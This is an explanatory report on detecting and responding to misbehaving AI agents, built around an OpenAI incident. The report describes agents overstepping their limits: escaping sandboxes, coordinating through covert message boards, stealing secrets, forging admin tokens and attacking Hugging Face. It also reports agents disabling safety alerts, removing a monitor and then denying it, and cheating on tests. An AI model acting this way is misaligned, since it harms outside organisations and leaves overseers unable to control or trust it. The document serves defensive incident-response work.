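The absence of top-severity alerts is weak evidence that nothing serious happened. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor missed in real use. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local set-ups, but that could still be nearly 20,000 of every 20 million runs.

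Monitoring had a larger gap outside internal coding. After the July break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of chains of thought had focused more on coding agents than on research workloads, which include training runs and tests. The break-in began in one such test, so the coverage figure of more than 99.9% didn't apply to it.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to tests of its frontier models and to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check for behaviour such as deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.

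OpenAI also claims that if its newer monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The actual alert came eight days after the breach began, so the newer monitor would have warned the team about nine days earlier, or more.

OpenAI made this claim in retrospect. It says hindsight helped it get better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A known case is easier to catch than a new one, and OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged that week.

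An earlier alert might not have been enough either. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### What published detection rates leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises their published results. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged such transcripts, but not how many passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees noticed independently. GovAI points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice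 only the obvious cases.

Suppose a monitor covers 90% of an organisation's agent activity and flags 95% of the attacks in that activity. Later filters pass half of the flagged attacks to reviewers, who recognise 80% of them. Multiplying the four figures gives 34%, so about two attacks in three go undetected, even though the organisation could truthfully report a detection rate of 95%.

GovAI makes five recommendations that would expose losses of this kind. The table compares them with disclosures described by Tarre, Pistillo and colleagues, and in the post on Anthropic's risk report.

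| GovAI's recommendation | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Anthropic has given sampling rates by type of traffic, and OpenAI a figure for internal coding |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to human review | Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising step before human review |
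| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate | Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Anthropic says people almost always review a flagged transcript within a week, and OpenAI's coding monitor finished within 30 minutes |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a sabotage test that the company calls easier than real use in several respects |

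Human review is the least tested part of monitoring. It matters as much to a company that deploys agents as to a laboratory, and the company can test its reviewers by placing a few synthetic attacks among its own transcripts and counting how many the reviewers escalate.

Outside testers can also find faults that a company's own tests miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

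### False alarms and the people who read them

Misbehaviour is rare in most agent activity, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. For example, an organisation might run one million sessions a month, 10 of which involve misbehaviour. In this example, its monitor catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag. The second column repeats the calculation with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

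| | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Flags read for each real case | 112 | 1,112 |
| Review time each month | about 168 hours | about 1,668 hours |

The first workload takes roughly one full-time employee and the second takes ten. Reading the tenth bad session would add only ten minutes, so nearly all the extra work comes from false alarms.

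A second filter can reduce the review workload. If another model discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, the first workload falls from 168 hours to just under ten. But the organisation then catches about eight of the ten bad sessions instead of nine, and if it has never tested the second filter, it won't know which cases it is missing.

Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of narrowing. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. After filtering and summarising, about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person.

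A small company with 5,000 sessions a month and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gets only about five false alarms a month, which take less than an hour to review. If bad sessions are as rare as in the example, it has one every 20 months. By then its reviewer will have dismissed about a hundred flags in a row and may expect the next one to be harmless too.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to take warnings less seriously after many false ones. Pistillo and colleagues describe a related pressure at AI laboratories, where the volume of work forces reviewers to choose between approving it with little thought and handing the review to more AI agents. Little direct evidence exists on how quickly reviewers of agents' transcripts tire, so an organisation should measure this among its own staff.

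US airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons among the real X-rays, and their employer records how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI laboratories test reviewers in a similar way, by planting flaws such as a code change containing a backdoor. Planted flaws give reviewers something to find, but the results probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

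Organisations need to prepare separately for sudden surges in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and a team handled 50 a week, clearing the queue would take almost two years. Reviewers would work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt whether that would be enough. Grouping related flags helps more. Reviewers should treat several hundred flags involving the same message board as one case and escalate it as soon as the pattern appears, without waiting for a verdict on each run. An increase in the time between flag and review should also trigger a warning.

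### Whether to train on flags

A developer with thousands of flagged runs will be tempted to use them to train the model out of the behaviour, but this could teach the model to hide its reasoning instead. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 training attempts. In 80 of them it writes down its plan and the monitor flags it, while in the other 20 nothing in its reasoning looks suspicious. If each flag lowers the reward, training discourages what the model did in the 80. The other 20 still earn full reward for finishing the task, so training encourages cheating with innocent-looking reasoning. Flags could fall sharply while much of the cheating continued, and investigators would lose some of their best evidence.

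Leaving flags out of training altogether also has a drawback, because the developer would be ignoring misbehaviour it knows about. OpenAI plans to use alignment reward models, which score behaviour, to discourage unsafe or misaligned conduct throughout reinforcement learning. It doesn't say whether these models will read the chain of thought. Penalising only actions puts less direct pressure on the reasoning, but the model being trained may still learn to avoid whatever the scoring model can detect.

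Keeping the reasoning out of the reward is also difficult. According to a summary of Anthropic's disclosures, published on the trading platform Webull, reasoning accidentally leaked into reward calculations in 2.7% or more of training episodes for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

A safer use of flags is to find and repair faulty training tasks. OpenAI found one in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the set-up to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Closing the flaw and withdrawing the reward removes the incentive to cheat without penalising the model for having written about it. Flags can also tell a developer when to halt a training run. If the developer keeps only the runs that produce few flags, this also puts some pressure on the model, but much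 less than penalising every flagged attempt would.

Developers that do train on flags should keep at least one monitor entirely out of training. If the training monitor flags less while the other monitor finds as much misbehaviour as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor's flags without behaving better.

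## The incident team: who is called, who decides and what happens first

Someone alerted by monitoring has to know whom to call, and somebody needs the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff noticed its agents misbehaving three times in the seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents kept working after the first two times, and after the third their cybersecurity tests stopped for only about two days.

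### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

Around 26 May, an internal team, which OpenAI's technical report doesn't name, saw that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. The board had started two weeks earlier, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking for it in Artifactory, the service from which agents fetched software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

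The team's observation didn't reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. On 5 July, they still didn't know that the board existed or understand why the messages mattered. A rule requiring anyone who sees an agent cross a boundary to tell the incident team the same day, even if the agent has done no harm, might have changed this. The need for such a rule is much clearer in hindsight. The early notes were requests for files and information, and the team that saw them had little reason to expect an attack on another company.

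It is still unclear why the observation went no further. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that OpenAI teams failed to raise alarms, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* includes the sighting among the warning signs, but neither gives a reason. In early August, Eastland's Bloomberg report on a talk by OpenAI staff, *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, still described the message boards as undetected. OpenAI disclosed the May sighting three weeks later. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The independent study by Wijk and colleagues can't supply that reasoning, because it examined the agents' behaviour and covered events only from 26 June.

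*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story republished by DT Next, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The emails don't explain what happened to the May observation, but employees who get that kind of answer may not bother to report the next oddity.

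The next warning was the scanning alert of 27 June, raised during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn security flaws into working attacks. The alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries connections across a network to see which machines respond. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't say why, though scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. Responders found the test's agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network.

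The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, which the responders apparently didn't know. Two days after the alert, agents were running their own code inside the service. The responders would have paused the test on 27 June if a rule had required them to pause any run that left its sandbox and to get a senior colleague's approval before letting it continue. This judgement relies much less on hindsight than the one about May, because the responders had already found the agents exchanging messages and moving through the network.

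Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and scripts that could run commands, and concluded that someone had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. They had a rebuilt version online within five and a half hours of opening the incident. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board out of folder names.

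The repair was quick, but OpenAI also needed a rule that the tests could not resume until someone had explained why the agents attacked the service, as well as how. A search for earlier incidents involving Artifactory should also have turned up the alert of 27 June, then eight days old. Less than 12 hours after the rebuilt service came online, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, which was another clue, though one that is easy to spot only in hindsight.

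### The alert that led to Hugging Face

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face attributed the break-in to autonomous AI agents in its 16 July announcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI could also have searched its agents' transcripts for Hugging Face's name, though that is a lot to expect of a company that did not know it was involved. Anthropic did something similar after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents of its own within a day. Any organisation whose agents can attack computers should now search its records whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified agents.

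OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own systems. OpenAI's event log records what the agents did before responders stepped in.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors |
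| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine on which Artifactory runs |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. A deadline for pausing them could have prevented most of what happened in between.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials found among the agents' stored files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

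OpenAI's technical report says some of the earlier signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, whereas its blog post, published the same day, says they "should have". "Could have" seems fair for the May sighting, but "should have" is right for 27 June.

### Who belongs on the team

Security staff handled the July outage as a break-in, which was correct but incomplete. A specialist in model behaviour might also have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had started cooperating. OpenAI now acknowledges that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit its usual incident categories, and that recognising it can require people from alignment, safety, security and model training.

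A team needs at least five kinds of expertise in the first hours.

| Role | Main job in the first hours |
|---|---|
| Security | Find out what the agent reached, cut off its access and replace credentials |
| Alignment research | Read the transcript and judge whether other runs are likely to do the same |
| Infrastructure | Suspend runs, copy machines and logs, and find every place where the model is running |
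| Legal | Stop the deletion of records and work out whom the organisation must notify |
| Communications | Prepare accurate messages for staff, customers and anyone the agent harmed |

A company that only deploys agents probably has no alignment researcher. The person who configured the agent can fill part of that role, with help from a named contact at the model's developer. When it signs the contract, the company should get that contact's details, including a phone number that somebody answers at night.

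The person who set the agent's task should join the call, because they know what the agent was supposed to do. They shouldn't decide whether the agent continues, since they probably want the results.

Each incident also needs one named owner, who assigns the work, settles disagreements and makes sure someone is handling every open question. The owner doesn't have to be the most senior person or the best engineer. If the incident lasts longer than a shift, the owner hands it over in writing and tells everyone who the new owner is. An internal team at OpenAI saw the board in May and responders found it in June, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that one person was responsible for following it in between.

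### Setting severity levels

Severity levels should depend on what the agent did and what it could reach. Its motive matters for the eventual fix but may take weeks to establish. The scheme below uses examples close to real cases, and organisations can adjust the times to suit their risks.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent escapes its sandbox, breaks into another organisation's system or gains administrator rights that nobody gave it | Call the incident team at any hour and pause all related runs within 30 minutes |
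| 2 | An agent switches off monitoring, or agents set up an unapproved way to communicate | Call the on-call responder at any hour and pause the run while they investigate |
| 3 | An agent disables a check for a whole project or lies to its user about what it did | Review the case the same day |
| 4 | An agent skips one check and the effects stay within its own task | Review the case within a week |

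Responders should raise a case's level if they find more runs with the same behaviour. When they can't choose between two levels, they should use the higher one until they know more. This will sometimes wake someone at night unnecessarily, so the team should review its levels every few months and lower those that keep producing false alarms.

OpenAI pages its security team immediately only for cases it rates P0. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases that the company rated lower. In one, an agent had another agent empty the lists of people who received safety alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them. In the other, an agent removed a monitor while moving some code and later denied doing so. OpenAI's systems did not automatically stop either run.

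If an agent cuts off the alerts, someone should be woken, even if that person then decides that the full team can wait until morning. Without alerts, nobody will hear about whatever happens next, including something that would deserve a P0. There is still a case for the lower rating, because neither agent was attacking anything and both were doing ordinary engineering work.

### Who may stop a run

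Pausing an agent is usually easy to reverse, so an organisation can let a junior responder do it without asking anyone. Deleting a machine is harder to reverse and should wait until the owner has confirmed that the team has a copy. Restarting needs the most caution, so someone outside the project should approve it, and both security and alignment staff should agree that they understand what went wrong.

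DT Next's account shows why it is difficult to leave such decisions to executives. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions. Senior people may be hard to reach early on a Sunday morning, and some are also responsible for release dates. A written rule that lets the on-call responder pause first and report afterwards avoids both problems.

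After the July incident, OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its most severe monitoring alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever is paged may end the experiment. The company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

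On 27 June the on-call staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because the agents really were scanning the network. This assumes that the alert would have counted as one of the most severe, since the rule doesn't apply to lower-rated alerts.

The rule might have saved several hours on 19 July. It allows 30 minutes for deciding, in addition to OpenAI's 30-minute target for notifying staff. Even if both steps had taken the full time, responders would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading stored secrets. In the more recent incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a 30-minute limit would have required OpenAI to pause the run about two hours earlier than it did, if the incident had been severe enough for the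 limit to apply.

Half an hour can still be too long. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, agents uploaded a specially constructed file to Hugging Face that made its servers reveal confidential data. By 05:04, 29 minutes later, they had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on their message board.

Automatic shutdown would be quicker, and OpenAI describes it as the end goal for severe problems. Anthropic's classifier for cybersecurity tests already works this way, but ending a task because of a false alarm destroys legitimate work. Suspending the run instead would reduce that loss, because a responder could let the agent continue from the same point.

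The 30-minute rule is part of a wider plan. OpenAI says it will write a protocol that defines which behaviours require escalation, which teams must join the response and who makes the main decisions. The triggers include attempts to get round boundaries or other organisations' security, and unauthorised coordination between agents. The decisions include pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying people affected and approving a restart. The company is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, so that responders don't have to find each run in an emergency. As of August, these were commitments, and their value will depend on whether staff follow them when a pause delays a release.

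Other developers need similar rules. DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. A company that only deploys agents can start by asking whether it could spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it could shut the AI down fast. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests these two questions in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

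### Cover at nights and weekends

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends. The last one reached OpenAI at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. Agents can work through the night, but a team that works only office hours is absent for more than three-quarters of the week.

A standing team consists of people whose main job is responding to incidents. They know the tools and one another, and they can spend quiet periods improving procedures. But keeping one person on shift around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays or illness. A company with few incidents may also struggle to keep such a team busy or in practice.

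On a rota, people with other jobs take turns answering alerts. Six people can cover nights and weekends if each is on call one week in six. They will know less about agents than specialists do, so they need short written instructions and permission to pause a run without asking anyone first. The people on call at OpenAI on 27 June investigated the alert, but they apparently had no rule for what to do when an agent was found outside its sandbox.

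A virtual team is a list of people who work together only when somebody calls them in. This suits lawyers, communications staff and others who are needed in only a few incidents. It works badly for the first response, because the people on the list may be asleep, on holiday or no longer with the company.

Most organisations should have a rota for the first response and a virtual team to support it. AI laboratories that run powerful agents day and night, especially in tests with reduced safeguards, also need a central standing team. Whatever the arrangement, a page that goes unanswered for a few minutes should go to a second person. If that person doesn't answer either, the system should suspend the run automatically.

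### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

NIST's general guidance on incident response, Special Publication 800-61, revised in April 2025, is a good base for the first hours. It builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, under which organisations should analyse and contain incidents, inform the right people, and protect the integrity of the evidence and the record of the investigation. Most of this applies to agents unchanged. The main differences are that one of the organisation's own systems may have caused the incident, many copies of that system may be running, and the organisation may still be using it on the same machines a week later.

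Responders should first preserve volatile evidence, which disappears when a machine shuts down or a program ends. It includes the contents of memory, running programs, open network connections and temporary files. For an agent, they should also save the transcript so far, the exact model version and its settings, and any messages other agents have left for it. They should store the copies where neither the agent nor anyone using its credentials can reach them.

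Stopping the agent at once may destroy some of this evidence, but leaving it running may allow more harm. Responders can avoid this choice with an agent, though not with a human intruder, because a model does nothing until its harness sends it the latest results and requests the next step. If responders block that request, the agent stops acting and everything on its machine stays as it was.

Suspending an agent does not stop programs it has already started. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents installed a script on the company's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. Suspending the agents would have left that script in place. Responders therefore also need to cut the affected machine's network connections, then freeze it and copy its memory and disk.

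If an agent is harming people or outside systems, responders should cut its connections first, even if that destroys evidence. If the agent is in a sandbox it cannot leave, they can take a minute or two to copy its memory. Letting an agent continue so that investigators can watch it is rarely worth the risk, because the developer can usually run the same model again later in a closed environment. However, OpenAI's decision to lock away its research model shows that this option may not last.

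When several agents are involved, responders should suspend them all at once, because stopping them one at a time gives the others a chance to adapt. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

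OpenAI's response is a good example of preserving evidence in time. Its agents had stored files in an account with an outside service, and the company arranged to save those files before removing them from public view. The files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. If OpenAI had just deleted everything, it might have taken much longer to discover what its agents had done.

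### Removing access and finding what the agents left behind

Once the agents have stopped, responders should revoke every credential the agents used or could have read. On 19 July that meant far more than the agents' own accounts, because they had read 956 secrets. Other people's credentials need attention too. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials on the internet, which only their owners or Hugging Face could replace.

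Revoking accounts isn't enough if agents can create new ones. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, which let them forge administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Six days later, agents running on a different model found a copy of the key, and code for using it, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They forged a new token and regained administrator access. Responders had to replace the signing key to make the forged tokens useless.

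Such leftovers can also cause a new incident. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had set up, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. An organisation should look for new accounts, scheduled tasks, altered software and unfamiliar files wherever the agents had access. It also needs to look outside its own systems, since agents may have left material in cloud storage, public datasets or a little-read wiki.

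Other versions of the model may still be running after a shutdown. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July they found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) still in use and shut it down too. The company had also stopped training and running models derived from the research model. Developers can avoid such a search by keeping an up-to-date list of where each version of a model runs and which later models came from it. A company that only deploys agents can keep a simpler list of its agents, their accounts and the people responsible for them.

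Wiping and rebuilding the affected machines comes last. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage in July because agents had controlled too much of the system for anyone to trust it. The infrastructure lead should confirm that the copies are complete and can be opened before anyone wipes the machines.

### Recording decisions while the incident is under way

The owner should start a decision log with the first call and ask one person to keep it. Each entry records the time, the decision, who made it, what they knew and who disagreed, and takes a minute or two to write. Without a log, people tend to remember being more certain than they were, particularly once they know how the incident ended.

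Responders need to record observations separately from interpretations in the log. On 27 June, for example, the responders had observed a port sweep, messages in Artifactory and agents using the service to move through the network. "This is normal in a hacking test" would have been an interpretation. If an entry had listed the observations separately and marked that explanation as unverified, responders on 5 July could have combined the observations with the administrator account and reached a different conclusion.

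The team also needs somewhere private to talk. Agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system during the attack, so they might have been able to read staff messages. Responders should keep the log and their conversations on a system that is set up before an incident and doesn't share accounts or passwords with the one they are investigating. A printed list of phone numbers is also useful, because an agent that controls the company directory can change the numbers in it.

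## Searching the records and reconstructing events

Once responders have stopped the agents and saved the evidence, investigators have to find the relevant parts. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Many transcripts from the July incident contained millions of tokens. One person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each. Investigators therefore search, take samples and have models do much of the reading, and they need to know roughly how much these methods miss.

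### Exact text, structured queries and models that read

An exact-text search finds every occurrence of a string or pattern of characters. It is fast, uses little computing power and gives the same answer every time. It suits anything with a fixed spelling, such as a credential's fingerprint, a web address or the option that skips a commit check.

A structured query uses the fields of a record, such as the time, user, tool or error code. It can list every run that used a certain tool after 1 June, or count the tool calls in each run. Some odd behaviour shows up only in these counts, because no particular word in the transcript would reveal it. For example, an agent that finishes a hard task in very few steps may have found an unintended shortcut.

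A model can read the records for meaning, as the monitors described earlier do. This kind of search costs far more, may give a different answer when repeated, and is sometimes wrong.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a keyword search missing relevant records. The paper, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and other organisations, sets out a procedure for log analysis, from defining the question to using the results. In its main example, agents had scored unexpectedly badly on hacking tests. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found agents declining to take steps that they called too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, and the wording varied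 between generations of models.

The researchers then defined four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and had a model sort the transcripts into them. The model read each transcript in full, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

The AI Security Institute's earlier study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, covers 6,390 transcripts of agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. Pass rates showed how often each agent failed, and the institute used the transcripts to find out whether the failures reflected a lack of skill. Many of the failures had other causes. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents made a tool call in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every time. Several gave up easily, with about 30% of their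 messages saying something like "the task can't be solved".

An investigator could count the missing tool calls with a structured query, but would probably need a model to find all the ways agents give up. The methods also work well one after the other. For example, a model may find that agents use a particular name for a workaround, and an exact search can then find that name in every transcript the organisation holds.

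Organisations don't have to build all this themselves, because the AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs have released an open-source program for it. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that the program comes with some ready-made scanners, which are automatic checks applied to each transcript. They include one for refusals and one for commands that fail because a tool is missing. From here on, "scanner" means a check that uses a model.

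### Checking a scanner against human labels

To find out whether a scanner works, people label a sample of transcripts themselves, ideally without seeing the scanner's results, and then compare their labels with those results. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of real cases that the scanner flagged. The F1 score combines them and reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect.

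Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 labelled samples. It achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused, and assigned the correct one of the four categories 99% of the time. While reviewing the results, the researchers found that their definitions didn't cover agents that abandoned the task while claiming it was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to their description of an indirect refusal.

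Most questions in an incident will be harder than this. A refusal is fairly clear, so one researcher could do the labelling. People disagree much more about whether an agent was being deceptive, so several people should label each transcript independently. The organisation also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the scanner's model, because another model may apply the same instructions differently.

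A common shortcut is to check only the transcripts the scanner flagged. This measures precision but not recall, the share of real cases that the scanner finds. Suppose a scanner searches 10,000 transcripts for agents that misled their users. It flags 100, and reviewers confirm 80, so its precision is 80%. The reviewers then read 200 of the other 9,900 at random and find one more case. If that sample is typical, the scanner missed about 50 cases and its recall is about 62%.

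Even if those 200 had contained no cases, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, which would mean almost 150 missed cases and a recall of about 35%. Reading records at random is a slow way to find rare behaviour. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner and having people label what it finds. To find cheating, for example, investigators could scan for any use of the internet.

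CAISI used several models to search its old test transcripts for cheating. Each model scored its suspicion from 1 to 10, gave a reason and listed the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case if the average score was at least 5. The message numbers let a person go straight to the passage. They also make scanners less likely to report things that aren't in the transcript, which sometimes happens.

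The search found little cheating. CAISI reports that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. In the Cybench cases, two OpenAI models found solutions on the internet, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. CAISI is right to call the percentages lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases.

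Detection became more reliable when CAISI told the reviewers how each task was meant to be solved. A company can do the equivalent by giving the scanner the agent's assignment and permissions. Without them, the scanner can't distinguish an agent that deleted a database against orders from one that had been asked to delete it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's report on their investigation is the most detailed public account of such a search after a real incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They used roughly $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

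Their evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the main message board, which contained 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split to send. After reassembly, the board held about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

To find the agents that had used the board, OpenAI searched its test transcripts for the board's location followed by "zz". Agents began their messages with those letters, which put the messages at the top of the listing. The search found 1,196 transcripts from the week of the attack, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

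The advantage of such a crude rule over a careful selection by experts is that everyone can see what it leaves out. It would miss an agent that communicated only through another channel. It would also have missed messages on the same board without the "zz", so Wijk and colleagues examined the remaining 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher. They found many traces of cheating but nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

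### Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those times within the limits of the investigation. The missing times made it hard to establish who had copied an idea from whom.

To get round the problem, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times in between by counting messages. If an agent saw 14:00 at message 100 and 14:10 at message 120, they would place message 110 at 14:05.

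They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the ones around it. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters and a time inside a cluster is easy to estimate. Where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript, the estimate could be badly wrong, and the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. The ten times that investigators had read from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

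The estimated times are accurate enough for a history of four days, but not for deciding which of two agents acted first in a given minute. One of the investigators' searches dated an apparent act of tampering to before the board existed. They think the estimated time or the order of the transcript was probably wrong, or that the act wasn't tampering. Recording the time of every tool call would have avoided most of this work.

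### What a sample of 100 messages can establish

Wijk and colleagues also needed to know how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The board and the transcripts are separate records, so if the transcripts were complete, they should contain the action that wrote every message.

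The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or a script that the agent had left running, but not the exact action. Most of these six messages came after the transcript broke off or during a period whose records had been lost. The search could not identify the author of one message.

The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The table shows what can be inferred from the sample alone. Its ranges are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

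| Question | Found in the sample | Plausible range for the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Is the author among the agents in the dataset? | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to almost 100% |
| Does a transcript contain the action that wrote the message? | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

The lower limit in the first row is the coverage at which a result this good becomes unlikely. If 5.45% of messages had authors outside the dataset, the chance of finding at most one such message in a sample of 100 would be 0.9455^100 + 100 × 0.0545 × 0.9455^99, or about 2.5%. So coverage below about 95% is unlikely, but 95% or 96% is still possible. The investigators' best estimate of "well over 95%" may well be right. If they had tried to trace 400 messages and failed on four, the evidence would have been stronger, with a lower limit of about 97.5%.

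Their estimate for the transcripts has some independent support. Using a different method, they calculated that container resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state, had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. That is consistent with the seven actions missing from the sample, some of which disappeared for other reasons.

A random sample of messages is also a poor way to find agents that post rarely. An agent that wrote ten of the 63,000 messages had less than a 2% chance of appearing in the sample, and an agent that never wrote to this board had no chance. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory, but agents also passed files to one another through outside services. If a single agent can do serious harm, investigators should search for its actions, for example by tracing every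 use of a stolen credential.

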